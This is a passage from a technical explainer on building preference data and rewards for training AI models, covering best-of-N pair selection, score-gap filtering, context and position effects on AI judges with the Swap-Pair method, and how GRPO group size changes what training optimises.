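score = log(P_best-of-N / P_base) + constant.

Let F be the share of the base distribution that is no better than a given response. The best of N draws is no better than that response only if all N draws are no better, which has probability F^N. If no single response has much probability of its own, it follows that

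score ≈ (N−1) × log F + constant.

If the rejected response is instead the worst of a separate pool of N responses, log F becomes log(F/(1−F)). Both formulas rank all responses in the correct order. But the score depends only on a response's percentile among the base model's outputs, so the difference in score between the 50th and 90th percentiles is the same whether the two responses differ slightly or enormously in quality.

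The choice of rejected response also determines where on the scale the reward model sees large differences:

| Score gap between | Random reject, N = 2 | Random reject, N = 8 | Worst of a separate pool, N = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st and 10th percentile | 2.3 | 16.1 | 16.8 |
| 50th and 90th percentile | 0.6 | 4.1 | 15.4 |
| 90th and 99th percentile | 0.1 | 0.7 | 16.8 |

With random rejects and N = 8, the reward model gives a bad response almost a 100% chance of beating a very bad one, but it gives a 99th-percentile response only a 66% chance of beating a 90th-percentile one. This matters because further training concentrates on the best responses.

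Combining the first formula with the drift penalty gives the ideal policy for these scores. If the reference model is also the base distribution, this policy behaves like choosing the best of 1 + (N−1)/β samples, where β is the size of the penalty. With β = 1, it reproduces best-of-N sampling exactly. With β = 0.1 and N = 8, it behaves like best-of-71.

### When both responses come from the same pool

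In practice, developers take both responses from one pool, and no such formula exists for that case. The chosen response is better than the rejected one in every pair, so the better of any two responses wins 100% of their comparisons, which no finite score gap can predict. Training therefore keeps widening the gaps until something else stops it, such as a limit on the size of the scores. Comparing the best response in the pool with a freshly drawn one avoids this, because the fresh response is sometimes better, and how often that happens determines how large the gap should be.

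Choosing a random response or the worst one as the reject then changes only how often each pair of responses appears. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, for reward models with bounded scores, the learned gaps approach those of the independent versions as N grows. The difference shrinks at least as fast as 1/(N−1) for random rejects and exponentially for worst rejects.

These results assume a perfect judge. If the judge instead picks winners according to Plackett–Luce, pairing the winner with a random other response gives the correct Bradley–Terry odds for any N, as the table of odds showed for three responses.

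### Margins against connectivity

A larger pool has a clear advantage because the gap between the scores of any two responses, which Pukdee and colleagues call the margin, grows in proportion to N. A reward model with a given amount of error is less likely to put two responses in the wrong order when the gap it is trained to learn is large.

The disadvantage is that the same few responses keep appearing. A middling response is the best of its pool only if no other draw is better, and the worst only if none is worse, and both become exponentially less likely as the pool size N grows. If the rejected response is always the worst in the pool, the comparison graph shrinks towards a single edge between the best response and the worst. If the rejected response is chosen at random, the graph becomes a star with the best response at its centre.

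Pukdee and colleagues measure this with what they call connectivity. For any two reward models, the mean squared difference between their score gaps can be computed on the training pairs and on the test pairs. Connectivity is the smallest possible ratio of the training value to the test value. If it is low, two reward models can nearly agree on the training pairs and still disagree much more on the test pairs. Connectivity plays the same role here as λ₂ did for a fixed set of candidates.

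When rejects are drawn independently at random, the lower bound on connectivity shrinks exponentially with N, but the upper bound contains a term that doesn't shrink, because random rejects keep linking ordinary responses to the top one. If all responses are equally likely, even a complete star, where every other response is compared only with the top one, keeps half the connectivity of comparing every pair. The strength of the top response probably does more harm than the lost connectivity, because lopsided comparisons give little information about the losing responses.

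The two effects meet in a bound on the reward model's accuracy. The error term is proportional to

(complexity term) / (N² × connectivity),

where the complexity term falls as the number of pairs grows. With few pairs, this term is large and a bigger N can reduce it through N². With many pairs the term is already small, so a bigger N has little left to improve.

### Testing the trade-off

Pukdee and colleagues first tested this on artificial data with 16 possible responses, a small neural network as the true reward, and independently drawn rejected responses. With few training pairs, larger pools gave higher accuracy. With 8,192 or more pairs, a pool of N = 2 did at least as well as any larger pool, and at 131,072 pairs it beat N = 8 by up to 10 percentage points.

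The second test used prompts from UltraFeedback, a broad public preference dataset. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated the responses, an existing reward model judged them, and the new reward model was a single linear layer on top of a frozen Llama model. Larger pools again helped when pairs were scarce. Training on 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as training on 8,192 pairs with N = 2, but required generating twice as many responses (32,768 instead of 16,384).

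On this dataset, small pools eventually matched large ones but never did better. Pukdee and colleagues suggest that connectivity matters less here because the test pairs were not spread evenly over all possible responses. Worst rejects did better than random rejects when there were few pairs, and the two did about equally well when there were many. Large pools therefore helped in both experiments but did harm only in the artificial one.

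The paper recommends a large N when labels are scarce and a small N when labels are easy to get, using the resources saved to make more pairs. This advice depends on what counts as a label. The paper counts picking the best of N responses as one label. Finding the best by knockout tournament takes N−1 comparisons, because every response except the winner has to lose once. The paper puts this at about log₂N comparisons, but that is the number of rounds.

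A judge who sees two responses at a time would therefore need 30,720 comparisons to produce the 2,048 pairs with N = 16, nearly four times as many as for the 8,192 pairs with N = 2. The advice makes sense if a person can pick out the best of many candidates at a glance, as with images, or if a reward model scores each response separately, but not if people have to read long answers two at a time.

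The study also assumes a perfect judge. If a judge slightly favours long answers, F measures a mixture of quality and length, and a larger N magnifies both. The study evaluates only the reward model, so it doesn't show which N produces the best language model.

### Choosing where the responses come from

A developer can also change the base distribution, for instance by using a weaker model or filtering the responses before choosing the best. A larger N widens the margin between any two responses, and the margin grows faster when more of the base distribution lies between them in quality. To widen particular margins, Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend generating many responses that fall between the ones that are most important for the reward model to distinguish.

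They tested the idea on three datasets by making responses in one band of quality more or less common. Each band covered 30 percentiles of the reward score. They then built 512 pairs with N = 4, choosing the rejected responses at random.

The safety experiments used PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with labels for harmful responses. The reward model has to separate harmful responses from acceptable ones, so mediocre responses should be useful. Accuracy was highest when low-scoring responses were added. It fell substantially when high-scoring responses were added, and it also fell when low-scoring ones were removed.

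The reasoning test used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and paired correct solutions with the most convincing wrong ones. Accuracy rose when the researchers removed middle-scoring responses and fell when they added high-scoring ones. They attribute this to the strength of the base model. Most of its solutions already scored around 25, about the same as the correct solutions in the test, while the wrong solutions averaged around 15. Adding more high-scoring responses would leave a smaller share between those two scores. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers had generally recommended producing many near-correct solutions for reasoning, and it would have been hard to predict which score range that meant. The reward model used for scoring was also poor at recognising correct mathematics, so they kept only test pairs in which the correct answer outscored the wrong one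 by at least 2 points.

For general instructions, they used UltraFeedback again. Adding responses in the middle or upper part of the range lowered accuracy, and removing some from the same region raised it. They conclude that general-purpose data should cover a broad range of quality, but call the supporting evidence from the score distributions weaker. The safety result is the clearest of the three and suggests that a developer who improves the generating model may need to keep some mediocre responses.

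### How far apart the two responses should be

Choosing from a large pool of responses and using the worst one as the rejected response both produce pairs with a wide gap in quality. Most experiments find that these pairs train better models than pairs with a small gap. *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* (Lin, Lu et al., 2025) trained a reward model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, used it to measure the score gap in every pair, and retrained on the pairs with the largest gaps. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the final language model's answers to the dataset's chosen responses. For each of the two kinds of subset, it gives the best result among the sizes tested.

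| Model and method | All pairs | Random subset | Large-gap subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B, RLHF | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% |
| Llama-2-7B, RLHF | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% |
| Mistral-7B, RLHF | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% |
| Llama-2-7B, DPO | 66.8% | 62.2% | 73.6% |

The best results came from keeping 40–60% of the pairs. Performance tended to drop as the filters approached their strictest settings, which Lin and colleagues attribute to the reward model learning an oversimplified preference.

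Wrong labels explain much of the benefit. Lin and colleagues had GPT-4 judge 512 of the pairs again, 12 times each. It agreed with the original label 83% of the time for the fifth of pairs with the largest gaps, but less than half the time for the fifth with the smallest gaps. The model therefore learned little or nothing about GPT-4's preferences from the labels on the small-gap pairs.

In two other experiments, pairs with larger score gaps also worked better. *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) trained on sets of 5,000 pairs in which the two responses' scores differed by one point, two points, or at least three. Larger gaps gave consistently better models, which the paper attributes partly to the judge making fewer errors on such pairs. *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization* (2025) generated four images per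 prompt and trained on all six pairs, only the pair with the largest gap, or only the pair with the smallest. The largest-gap pairs gave a stronger training signal, while the smallest-gap pairs made the model worse.

The widest possible gap is not always best, though. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) varied where both responses fell in the pool's distribution of scores. Results improved as the chosen response got better, but they were best when the rejected response scored about two standard deviations below the mean. This setting gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a length-corrected win rate of 48.2%, about three points more than conventional pair selection. If scores follow a bell curve, the worst of about 30 responses is typically two standard deviations below the mean. The worst response in a much larger pool would score even lower.

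Pairs with small gaps may also be useful. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) selects pairs in which DPO's own scores for the two responses are close. These scores are computed from changes in the language model's probabilities. Such pairs are harder for the model, so it may have more to learn from them. The DPO loss gives this some support, since *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) shows that every pair starts with a gradient weight of one half, and the weight falls as the model learns to separate the two responses.

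Part of the disagreement comes from using "gap" for two different things. A large gap in the judge's scores suggests that the label is right, while a small gap in the model's own scores suggests that the model has not yet learned it. Pairs with both should be the most useful. But this distinction doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because Lin and colleagues also used DPO's own scores in their DPO experiment and still did better with large gaps. A small gap in the model's scores can mean either a hard but correct label or a wrong one, and in human data with many doubtful labels, wrong labels may be the more common cause. When labels are reliable, as with automatic checks of mathematical answers, a small gap is less likely to mean that the label is wrong.

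The training method also matters. *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025) proves that DPO converges faster on pairs with large gaps if the model's probabilities already agree with the rewards, but faster convergence can also move the model further from its reference. *ξ-DPO* (2026), a variant that reduces the influence of pairs whose gap exceeds a threshold, needed different thresholds for datasets with small and large gaps, and a setting that worked on one dataset weakened performance on another.

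A developer can also create a large gap by making the rejected response terrible, but this doesn't improve the chosen one. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that if the data contain no excellent responses, the loss doesn't directly train the model to produce them, however clear the preferences are.

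## How other candidates in view change a judge's choice

The Plackett–Luce model assumes that a judge's preference between A and B stays the same whatever else is on the list. In the earlier examples, every verdict was consistent, and adding a third response, C, changed the ranking of A and B only because of how the verdicts were combined into one score. But a judge's own verdict on A and B can also change when C is in view, which puts the error in the data before anyone fits a model.

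### Decoys and compromises in human choice

In *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, Huber, Payne and Puto (1982) measured how consumers' choices between two products changed when the researchers added a third option, the decoy. A decoy is worse than one product, the target, in every respect, but better than the other product in at least one.

Suppose beer A costs $2 and has a quality rating of 50, while beer B costs $3 and is rated 70. Beer D costs $2.50 and is rated 40. D is more expensive and worse than A, but cheaper than B, so it is a decoy for A, the target. Adding D tends to make A more popular, even though nobody has a good reason to buy D. *Notes on (Huber et al. 1982)*, a summary of the experiments, reports that the target's share rose by an average of 9.2 percentage points.

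Any rise in an existing option's share breaks regularity, the rule that a new option can take buyers from the existing options but can't bring them any. Regularity holds if each person has a fixed ranking, however much people disagree, and it also holds under Plackett–Luce. So neither disagreement nor separate noise in the judge's impression of each option can explain a decoy effect.

One possible explanation is that people rank the options on each attribute separately and then add up the ranks, as a Borda count does with voters' rankings. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) shows that this kind of rule can reverse a choice. In the beer example, suppose a buyer gives each beer 1 point for every rival it beats on price and 1.5 points for every one it beats on quality. With only A and B on sale, A gets 1 point and B gets 1.5, so the buyer chooses B.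 With D added, A beats both rivals on price and one on quality, for 3.5 points. B beats both on quality and neither on price, for 3 points, so the buyer switches to A.

The compromise effect is different because the added option need not be worse than any existing option. *Choice by Rejection* (2021) traces the effect to Itamar Simonson's 1989 work and describes it as a tendency to avoid extreme options. If the shop adds a $5 beer with a rating of 90, B becomes the middle option and may gain buyers from A.

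Later researchers questioned how often decoys work outside such stylised examples. *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect* (2014) reports 91 attempts to produce the effect across 23 types of product. Only 11 gave a reliable effect, and the effect was much smaller when pictures or verbal descriptions distinguished the options. In other experiments, it usually disappeared when people tasted a drink or saw a photograph instead of reading a number. Huber and co-authors replied in 2014 that the effect requires people to notice that the decoy is worse and to have no strong preference beforehand. A later experiment with films met both conditions and still showed no effect.

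AI judges mostly see text and images, which are closer to the cases where the decoy effect is weak in humans. *Instructed to Bias*, a 2023 paper, found decoy effects in language models trained to follow instructions, but it used choices between products with listed attributes. Finding out whether a judge of essays or pictures shows the effect requires testing that judge.

### Sen's condition

The economist Amartya Sen stated the relevant requirement in 1971. If w(S) is the choice from a set S, and d is a new option, then

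w(S ∪ {d}) = w(S) or d.

Adding an option should either leave a judge's choice unchanged or move it to the new option. For example, if a judge chooses A over B, adding an option worse than both should not make the judge choose B.

A strong new option might give a judge a good reason to reconsider how A compares with B. For instance, an excellent answer with a worked example could show the judge why a worked example matters. This justification is much less convincing when the judge considers the new option worse than both A and B.

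### Fifty worse images

Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *One Worse Image Flips the Winner*, tested Sen's condition on models that judge AI-generated images. In one example, Qwen3-VL-32B saw three images for a prompt and confidently chose image A, which people had also ranked first. The researchers then added an image made for a different prompt. The model gave this image 1.1 out of 10 when scoring it alone, and preferred both A and B, another of the original three, in direct comparisons with it. But when shown all four images, the model chose B with near certainty.

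To measure how common this is, they took prompts with nine images each, which people had already ranked, and used the top three as A, B and C. They then looked for images that the judge being tested considered worse than both A and B. Each had to score at least one point lower when the judge rated it alone, and lose to both A and B in either order of presentation. For each set, they tried up to fifty of these images, adding one at a time, and recorded whether the winner depended on which one they had added.

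Any change to the input can change a close decision, so the researchers repeated the test with fifty copies of one worse image, with slight differences in brightness, position and compression. The table shows how often the winner varied.

| Judge | Fifty worse images | Fifty copies of one | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 40.1% | 9.0% | 31.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 39.5% | 17.1% | 22.4 |
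| InternVL3.5-38B | 33.6% | 10.1% | 23.5 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 45.3% | 18.1% | 27.2 |
| UnifiedReward-7B | 46.4% | 17.6% | 28.9 |

Almost all the changes were between A, B and C. With Qwen3-VL-32B, the added image itself won only 0.1% of the time.

These percentages show how often at least one of fifty images changes the result, so they are much higher than the rate for a typical single image. Adding one worse image to a set of three changed Qwen3-VL-8B's choice in 26.8% of sets, compared with 26.2% for a copy from the control group and 22.4% for a plain grey square. Fifty ordinary images from other prompts, not checked to be worse, also changed the winner about as often as the fifty selected ones. The judges seem to be sensitive to whatever else is in view, rather than to bad images in particular. Checking that the added images are worse still matters because it rules out the possibility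 that a new image gave the judge a good reason to reconsider.

The effect is strongest when the decision is close. When Chang and colleagues used the images that people had ranked first, fifth and ninth, the excess for Qwen3-VL-32B fell from 22.4 to 8.8 points. The effect persisted in larger sets. With seven images plus the added one, Qwen3-VL-8B had an excess of 24.9 points.

The researchers also tested the images that worked best against Qwen3-VL-8B on Claude Opus 5.5, a closed model. Three such images per set changed Claude's choice in 15.8% of sets, compared with 20.0% for near-identical copies and 18.3% for asking again, so the effect did not transfer. This doesn't show that closed models are immune, because the researchers could not search for images that work specifically against Claude.

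### The order of the candidates

Reordering the images had a larger effect than adding one. Across 128 groups of eight images, shuffling changed Qwen3-VL-8B's top choice 62.5% of the time, although repeating a message unchanged always gave the same answer. If a developer converted the judge's ranking into GRPO advantages, the shuffle would flip the sign of at least one image's advantage in 89% of groups. Training would then make the model more or less likely to generate that image depending on where it appeared in the judge's message.

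When reordering the images changed the judge's choice, people could see the difference in quality. On a separate benchmark with human ratings, the two chosen images differed by an average of 0.48 points on a five-point scale, while the best image for a prompt beat a random one by only 0.62 points.

The direction of position bias depends on the format. When Qwen3-VL-8B compared two images, it chose the annotators' preferred image 86.6% of the time when that image came first, but only 45.1% when it came second. With eight images in one message, it favoured the end of the list, choosing one of the last two images 55% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. Part of this preference for later images comes from their number labels. When Chang and colleagues reversed the numbers on three images without moving them, the last image's share of wins fell from 45% to 19%.

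A common remedy is to show the list in several orders and average the judge's probabilities. Averaging over eight orders reduced the share of groups in which shuffling changed the top choice from 62.5% to 25.0%. But it left most of the effect of added images. In the fifty-image test, the excess was 26.3 points for Qwen3-VL-8B and 24.7 for Qwen3-VL-32B, slightly higher than without averaging for the larger model. The added image appears in every order, so there is no reason for averaging to cancel its influence.

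Other technical fixes did no better. Correcting for the judge's preference for certain labels left an excess of 30.8 points on Qwen3-VL-8B, and preventing the model from mixing information between images as it encoded them did not reduce the excess. Rating each image alone and dropping the weakest before showing the list reduced the excess to 3.8 points. This filter fails when the added image is only slightly worse than the others, because the image then stays on the list.

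### Evidence from text judges

Most preference training for language models uses text, where the evidence is less thorough. Tripathi and colleagues had two Llama 3 models rank three responses (A, B and a third), then replaced the third and asked again. The order of A and B reversed in 7.1% of cases for the 70-billion-parameter model and 10.5% for the 8-billion-parameter model. When the third response was listed first, the rates rose to 13.5% and 17.0%. The study had no control like the near-identical images, so some of these reversals may be cases where the model rated A and B almost equally and any change to the prompt would have reversed them.

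Chang and colleagues did include that control in a smaller test with text. Qwen3-VL-8B chose among three written answers to a question about an image, one of them verified as worse. In 45.9% of 486 cases, the winner depended on which worse answer they added, compared with 9.7% for the control. The excess of 36.2 percentage points is larger than for images, but it comes from one judge.

*Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking* (2024) tested removing options instead. Removing the correct answer considerably changed how language models ranked the remaining options, and removing a wrong answer had a smaller but noticeable effect. The models were also inconsistent when asked to list the worst option first instead of the best. Each model produced the exact reverse of its original ranking less than 45% of the time.

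Added options can also change a model's choice in ways that don't resemble the human decoy effect. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) tested a model called Jev on datasets that include BANKING77, where the task is to sort bank customers' questions into categories. Adding one category changed the top choice in 5–6% of cases, and adding a paraphrase of an existing category changed it in 15%. In cases where the top choices were close, the rates were 14–16% and 31%. Some of the changes caused by paraphrases may be harmless, if the model only switched to the new wording of the same category.

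Adding a category similar to the wrong answer took probability away from the wrong answer, which helped the right one. The average shift was 0.099 in log-odds, enough to move an even choice to about 52.5% in favor of the right answer. Decoys shown to people have the opposite effect and help the option they most resemble, so a developer can't rely on the consumer research to predict which response an extra candidate will help.

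These results weaken the case for splitting long rankings into pairs. After the split, the training data record that A beat B but usually not which other responses the judge could see. If those responses affected the verdict, they become another form of hidden context, and the reward model cannot account for their effect.

### Swap-Pair

The most direct solution is to show the judge only two candidates at a time. Chang and colleagues' method, Swap-Pair, presents every pair of candidates, x and y, twice, once in each order. It then adds the judge's log-odds for x over y from the two answers to get a margin.

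Suppose the judge prefers x by 0.4 in log-odds, and whichever image comes first gets a bonus of 1.0. The log-odds for x are then 1.4 when x comes first and −0.6 when it comes second. A developer who asks only once would conclude that the first image is better, whichever one it is. Asking in both orders and counting one vote per answer gives a tie. Adding the two log-odds instead gives a margin of 1.4 − 0.6 = 0.8, so the bonus cancels and x wins. Such ties are common. Qwen3-VL-8B chose the first image in both orders for 45% of the pairs among A, B and C.

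Pairwise verdicts can form cycles, so the method also needs a rule for choosing a winner. Swap-Pair uses the cover rule from tournament theory. One candidate covers another if it beats that candidate and everything that candidate beats. The rule removes all covered candidates, repeats this until no remaining candidate covers another, and then chooses the survivor with the most wins over other survivors. If several survivors tie, it compares their total margins against one another.

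In one real case, Qwen3-VL-8B's verdicts on four images were as follows.

| Image | Beats | Wins without D | Wins with D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 1 | 1 |
| B | C and D | 1 | 2 |
| C | A and D | 1 | 2 |
| D | A | – | 1 |

Without D, the other three images form a cycle with one win each, and A wins on total margins. If a developer adds D and counts wins, B and C tie for first, and B wins because it beat C. Adding D therefore changes the choice from A to B, even though D doesn't win. Under the cover rule, C covers D because C beats both D and A, the only image that D beats. The rule therefore removes D and still chooses A.

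Chang and colleagues prove that adding a covered candidate never changes the winner as long as the verdicts on the other pairs stay the same, which they do when each message contains only two images. The guarantee doesn't apply to a new candidate that beats the old winner and that no other candidate covers, but there is some reason to let such a candidate affect the result.

With Swap-Pair, the excess in the fifty-image test fell to between 0 and 1.4 points on all five judges. Most of this improvement comes from showing two images at a time. Simpler pairwise methods also had an excess of at most 3.8 points on the two Qwen judges, and 99.6% of the added images lost every comparison, so almost any counting rule can handle them easily. The cover rule protects against cycles, which occurred in only 4.3% of 256 groups of eight images.

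### Choosing the best of eight

A stable method can still choose badly, so Chang and colleagues also measured the quality of the chosen images. They generated eight images for each of 256 prompts with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and had Qwen3-VL-8B choose one per prompt with each method. They scored the choices with HPSv2.1, a separate model trained to predict human preferences. A random choice counts as 0% of the achievable gain and the highest-scoring image as 100%. They also used a public benchmark with nine human-rated images per prompt.

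| What the judge sees | Calls for eight images | Share of gain, HPSv2.1 | Share of gain, human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each image alone (pointwise) | 8 | 43.1% | 31.0% |
| All images together (listwise) | 1 | 47.5% | 27.6% |
| All together, averaged over every starting position | 8 | 58.0% | 33.8% |
| Each pair in one order | 28 | 47.7% | 30.7% |
| Each pair in both orders, counting votes | 56 | 56.1% | 35.1% |
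| Each pair in both orders, Swap-Pair | 56 | 64.2% | 38.0% |

Swap-Pair did best on both measures, although under human ratings its lead over counting votes was small enough to be due to chance. Pairwise judging with each pair shown in only one order took 28 calls and did no better than a single list, because the position bias remained.

Swap-Pair's main drawback is the number of judge calls it needs, which is 56 for eight candidates and 240 for sixteen. On the researchers' hardware, Swap-Pair took 4.9 seconds to judge a group of eight, compared with 0.2 seconds for one list and 1.7 seconds for eight lists. Averaging eight lists gave about 60% of Swap-Pair's improvement over one list with a seventh of the calls, so it may be the better choice when compute for judging is limited.

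Developers who only need a winner can also stop comparing early. A candidate that beats every other one covers them all, so 14 calls are enough to confirm it. Starting with the top choice from one list and switching, when necessary, to an image that beats it would have taken an average of 24.3 calls per group and produced the same choices.

### Using the verdicts as a training reward

GRPO needs a score for every image in the group, so early stopping doesn't help. For GRPO, Swap-Pair leaves out the cover rule and rewards each image with the share of the other seven that it beats, counting a tie as half. If one image loses to all the others, replacing it with another that also loses to all of them leaves every reward unchanged. Under the listwise reward, in 43.7% of groups, the choice among the other seven images depended on which weak image was the eighth. The figure was 26.1% when the eighth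 images were near-identical copies of one weak image.

Chang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with several rewards from the same judge. They did 16 training runs per reward, all with groups of eight. The table shows how often HPSv2.1 scored the trained model's image higher than the original model's. The 600-step results come from separate runs.

| Reward | After 200 steps | After 600 steps |
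|---|---|---|
| Listwise | 55.0% | 58.6% |
| Pointwise | 56.2% | – |
| Listwise, averaged over eight orders | 62.1% | 67.2% |
| Pairs in one order | 62.6% | 68.1% |
| Pairs in both orders, counting votes | 63.2% | 69.9% |
| Swap-Pair | 66.4% | 74.3% |

After 200 steps, Swap-Pair was 11.4 points ahead of the listwise reward, with a 95% interval of 7.3 to 15.5. People preferred its images to the listwise-trained model's in 58.6% of 1,500 judgements. Its advantage over counting votes is less certain. With 24 runs each, the difference after 200 steps was 2.6 points, with an interval that included zero.

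The extra calls raised the time per training step from 43.6 to 81.2 seconds, but they were worthwhile here. After 600 steps and 7.3 GPU-hours, the listwise reward was still behind the level Swap-Pair had reached in 200 steps and 4.5 GPU-hours. This result depends on how long judging takes compared with generation, and in this experiment producing the images and updating the model took 41.8 seconds of each step. With eight long written answers, the judge would have to read each one 14 times. No comparable training experiment has tested whether the gain for text would justify that.

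### Why compare candidates at all

Rating each candidate alone also prevents other candidates from affecting the score, and it needs only eight calls for eight candidates. The argument against it is that some differences are hard to notice without a comparison. In 1998 the psychologist Christopher Hsee asked people to value two sets of dinnerware. One had 24 intact pieces, and the other had the same 24 plus seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones. Among people who saw only one set, those who saw the smaller set valued it more highly than those who saw the larger set valued theirs, but people who saw both preferred the larger one.

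Chang and colleagues found that pairwise comparison had a similar advantage in close decisions. When Qwen3-VL-8B's separate ratings of two images differed by less than half a point, Swap-Pair agreed with the human ranking 4.8 percentage points more often than the ratings did. When the ratings differed by two points or more, the advantage was 0.1 percentage points. A developer could therefore rate every candidate separately and ask pairwise questions only about those with similar ratings.

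Comparison helps less when the most noticeable difference between responses is one that shouldn't count. In Tripathi and colleagues' tests, an assertive tone flipped many pairwise verdicts, and it had the largest effect when the worse response had broken only one or two of its three formatting instructions. Swap-Pair would not fix this, because the assertive response has the same advantage in both orders. For instruction-following and factual correctness, Tripathi and colleagues recommend scoring each response separately.

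## How group size changes what GRPO optimises

GRPO compares each reward with the mean and standard deviation of its group. Both are rough estimates when the group is small, so a larger group reduces noise, but it can also change what GRPO optimises. With the same model, prompts and rewards, GRPO can favour one answer with groups of two and a different one with groups of eight.

### The target at G = 2 and in large groups

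In a group of two, both rewards are the same distance from their mean, and that distance equals the standard deviation. GRPO divides each reward's difference from the mean by the standard deviation, so the higher reward gets an advantage of +1 and the lower gets −1. Rewards of 0.51 and 0.50 therefore produce the same advantages as rewards of 10 and 0.

Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, worked out the target that follows from this. Leaving aside the drift penalty, training with G = 2 maximises

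P(new response earns more) − P(new response earns less),

where the opponent is a response from the current model. Without ties, this is the win rate on a different scale. Nash learning uses the same kind of target.

As G grows, the group's mean and standard deviation approach the true values for the current model, and the target approaches

(average reward of the new model − average reward of the current model) / (standard deviation of the current model's rewards).

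The size of each reward now matters, and a response that usually wins can still have the lower average.

### A safe answer and a risky one

Suppose a model gives a safe answer to a prompt half the time and a risky answer the other half. The safe answer always earns a reward of 1. The risky answer earns 10 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise, so it averages 4. In a direct comparison, the safe answer wins 60% of the time.

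With G = 2, the safe answer is paired with another safe answer half the time and ties, for an advantage of zero. Otherwise it wins with probability 0.6 and loses with probability 0.4. Its expected advantage is 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.4) = +0.10, so training makes it more common. In very large groups, the mean reward is 2.5 and the standard deviation is 3.77. The safe answer's expected advantage is then (1 − 2.5)/3.77, or about −0.40, so training makes it rarer.

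The next table gives the values in between, calculated by summing over every possible group. The risky answer's expected advantage is always the value shown with the opposite sign.

| Group size (G) | Safe answer, with the division | Safe answer, without the division |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.10 | −0.75 |
| 3 | +0.07 | −1.00 |
| 4 | +0.01 | −1.13 |
| 5 | −0.06 | −1.20 |
| 8 | −0.20 | −1.31 |
| Very large | −0.40 | −1.50 |

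The preferred answer flips between G = 4 and G = 5 because groups that contain both a 10 and a 0 become more common as G grows. In a group with rewards of 1, 10 and 0, the safe answer earns the 1. It beats one rival and loses to the other, so two separate comparisons would cancel out. But GRPO measures each reward against the group mean, which the 10 raises to 3.67, so the safe answer gets an advantage of −0.59.

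The flip at a group size of five applies to a model that gives both answers equally often. If the model already gives the safe answer almost always, a risky answer usually appears alone among safe ones. Its advantage is then √(G−1) if it pays off and −√(G−1) if it doesn't, however large the payoff is. The average advantage is −0.2√(G−1), so training makes the risky answer even rarer at any finite group size. With G = 8, the average update therefore moves an evenly split model towards the risky answer, but moves a model that almost always gives the safe answer further towards the safe one.

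### Without the division

If the developer only subtracts the group mean, the expected advantage of a response is

(1 − 1/G) × (its average reward − the model's average reward).

The factor 1 − 1/G appears because each response's own reward is part of the mean that GRPO subtracts from it. The factor is 0.5 for G = 2 and 0.875 for G = 8. It is the same for every response, so it acts like a change in the learning rate and never changes a sign. The last column of the table shows that the risky answer is ahead at every group size. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) derives the same factor for right-or-wrong rewards, where the target is the average success rate.

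This holds only if a response's reward doesn't depend on the rest of its group. Some developers add a bonus for responses that differ from the others, to keep the model's answers varied. A response that stands out also raises the other responses' bonuses, which increases the group mean that GRPO subtracts from its reward. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, show that training gives such a bonus only (G−2)/(2(G−1)) of its proper weight. This fraction is zero for G = 2, because both responses get the same bonus and it cancels. It is one third for G = 4 and three sevenths for G = 8, and it never reaches one half.

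They tested this on a 9-billion-parameter model that chose among four options worth 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, plus a bonus for differing from the rest of the group. With a bonus weight of 1, the total reward is highest when the model chooses the best option 54% of the time. Their formula predicts that a model trained using GRPO without the division will choose it 100% of the time with G = 2, 87.5% with G = 4 and 79% with G = 8. In each of the 12 training runs with an exact prediction, the model's four probabilities differed from the predicted ones by at most 0.018 in total.

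### Where training settles

Vojnovic and Yun also calculated where training comes to rest when the drift penalty is included. Take two answers with fixed rewards, and let π be the probability of the better one. At the resting point, the pull of the penalty balances the push of the rewards:

G = 2: β(π − π_ref) = π(1 − π)

Large G: β(π − π_ref) = √(π(1 − π))

The square root of a number between zero and one is larger than the number, so large groups have a stronger effect. At π = 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.09 for small groups and 0.30 for large ones. Solving the equations gives the following results.

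| Penalty weight β | Better answer at the start | At rest, G = 2 | At rest, large G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% | 91% | 99% |
| 0.2 | 1% | 80% | 96% |
| 0.04 | 50% | 98% | 99.96% |

The size of the reward gap doesn't appear in either equation because, with only two possible rewards, the division cancels it at every group size. GRPO therefore favours an answer that scores 0.51 over one that scores 0.50 as strongly as it would if the rewards were 10 and 0. Standard RLHF multiplies each probability by exp(r/β), so with a gap of 0.01 and β = 0.2 it would move an even split between the two answers to only about 51% for the higher-scoring one.

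The calculation assumes that the probabilities for each prompt can move separately, although a real model uses the same parameters for every prompt. It solves for a fixed point, where the model that produced the responses is also optimal given those responses, but doesn't show that training will get there. It also leaves out clipping, which limits how far one update can move a probability. This is probably harmless for small steps. Gao and colleagues prove that, without a drift penalty, clipping doesn't move the fixed points, although reusing each batch for several updates shifted them slightly in simulations.

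The form of the penalty matters more. GRPO's penalty was meant to estimate the KL divergence used in standard RLHF, KL(π‖π_ref). Vojnovic and Yun show that at a fixed point its gradient instead matches that of the reverse divergence, KL(π_ref‖π), which grows more steeply as any answer's probability approaches zero. With the standard divergence, the 91% in the first row would be 99.3%, and in large groups the better answer would have all the probability. Changing the penalty can therefore affect the result as much as changing the group size.

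### Right-or-wrong rewards

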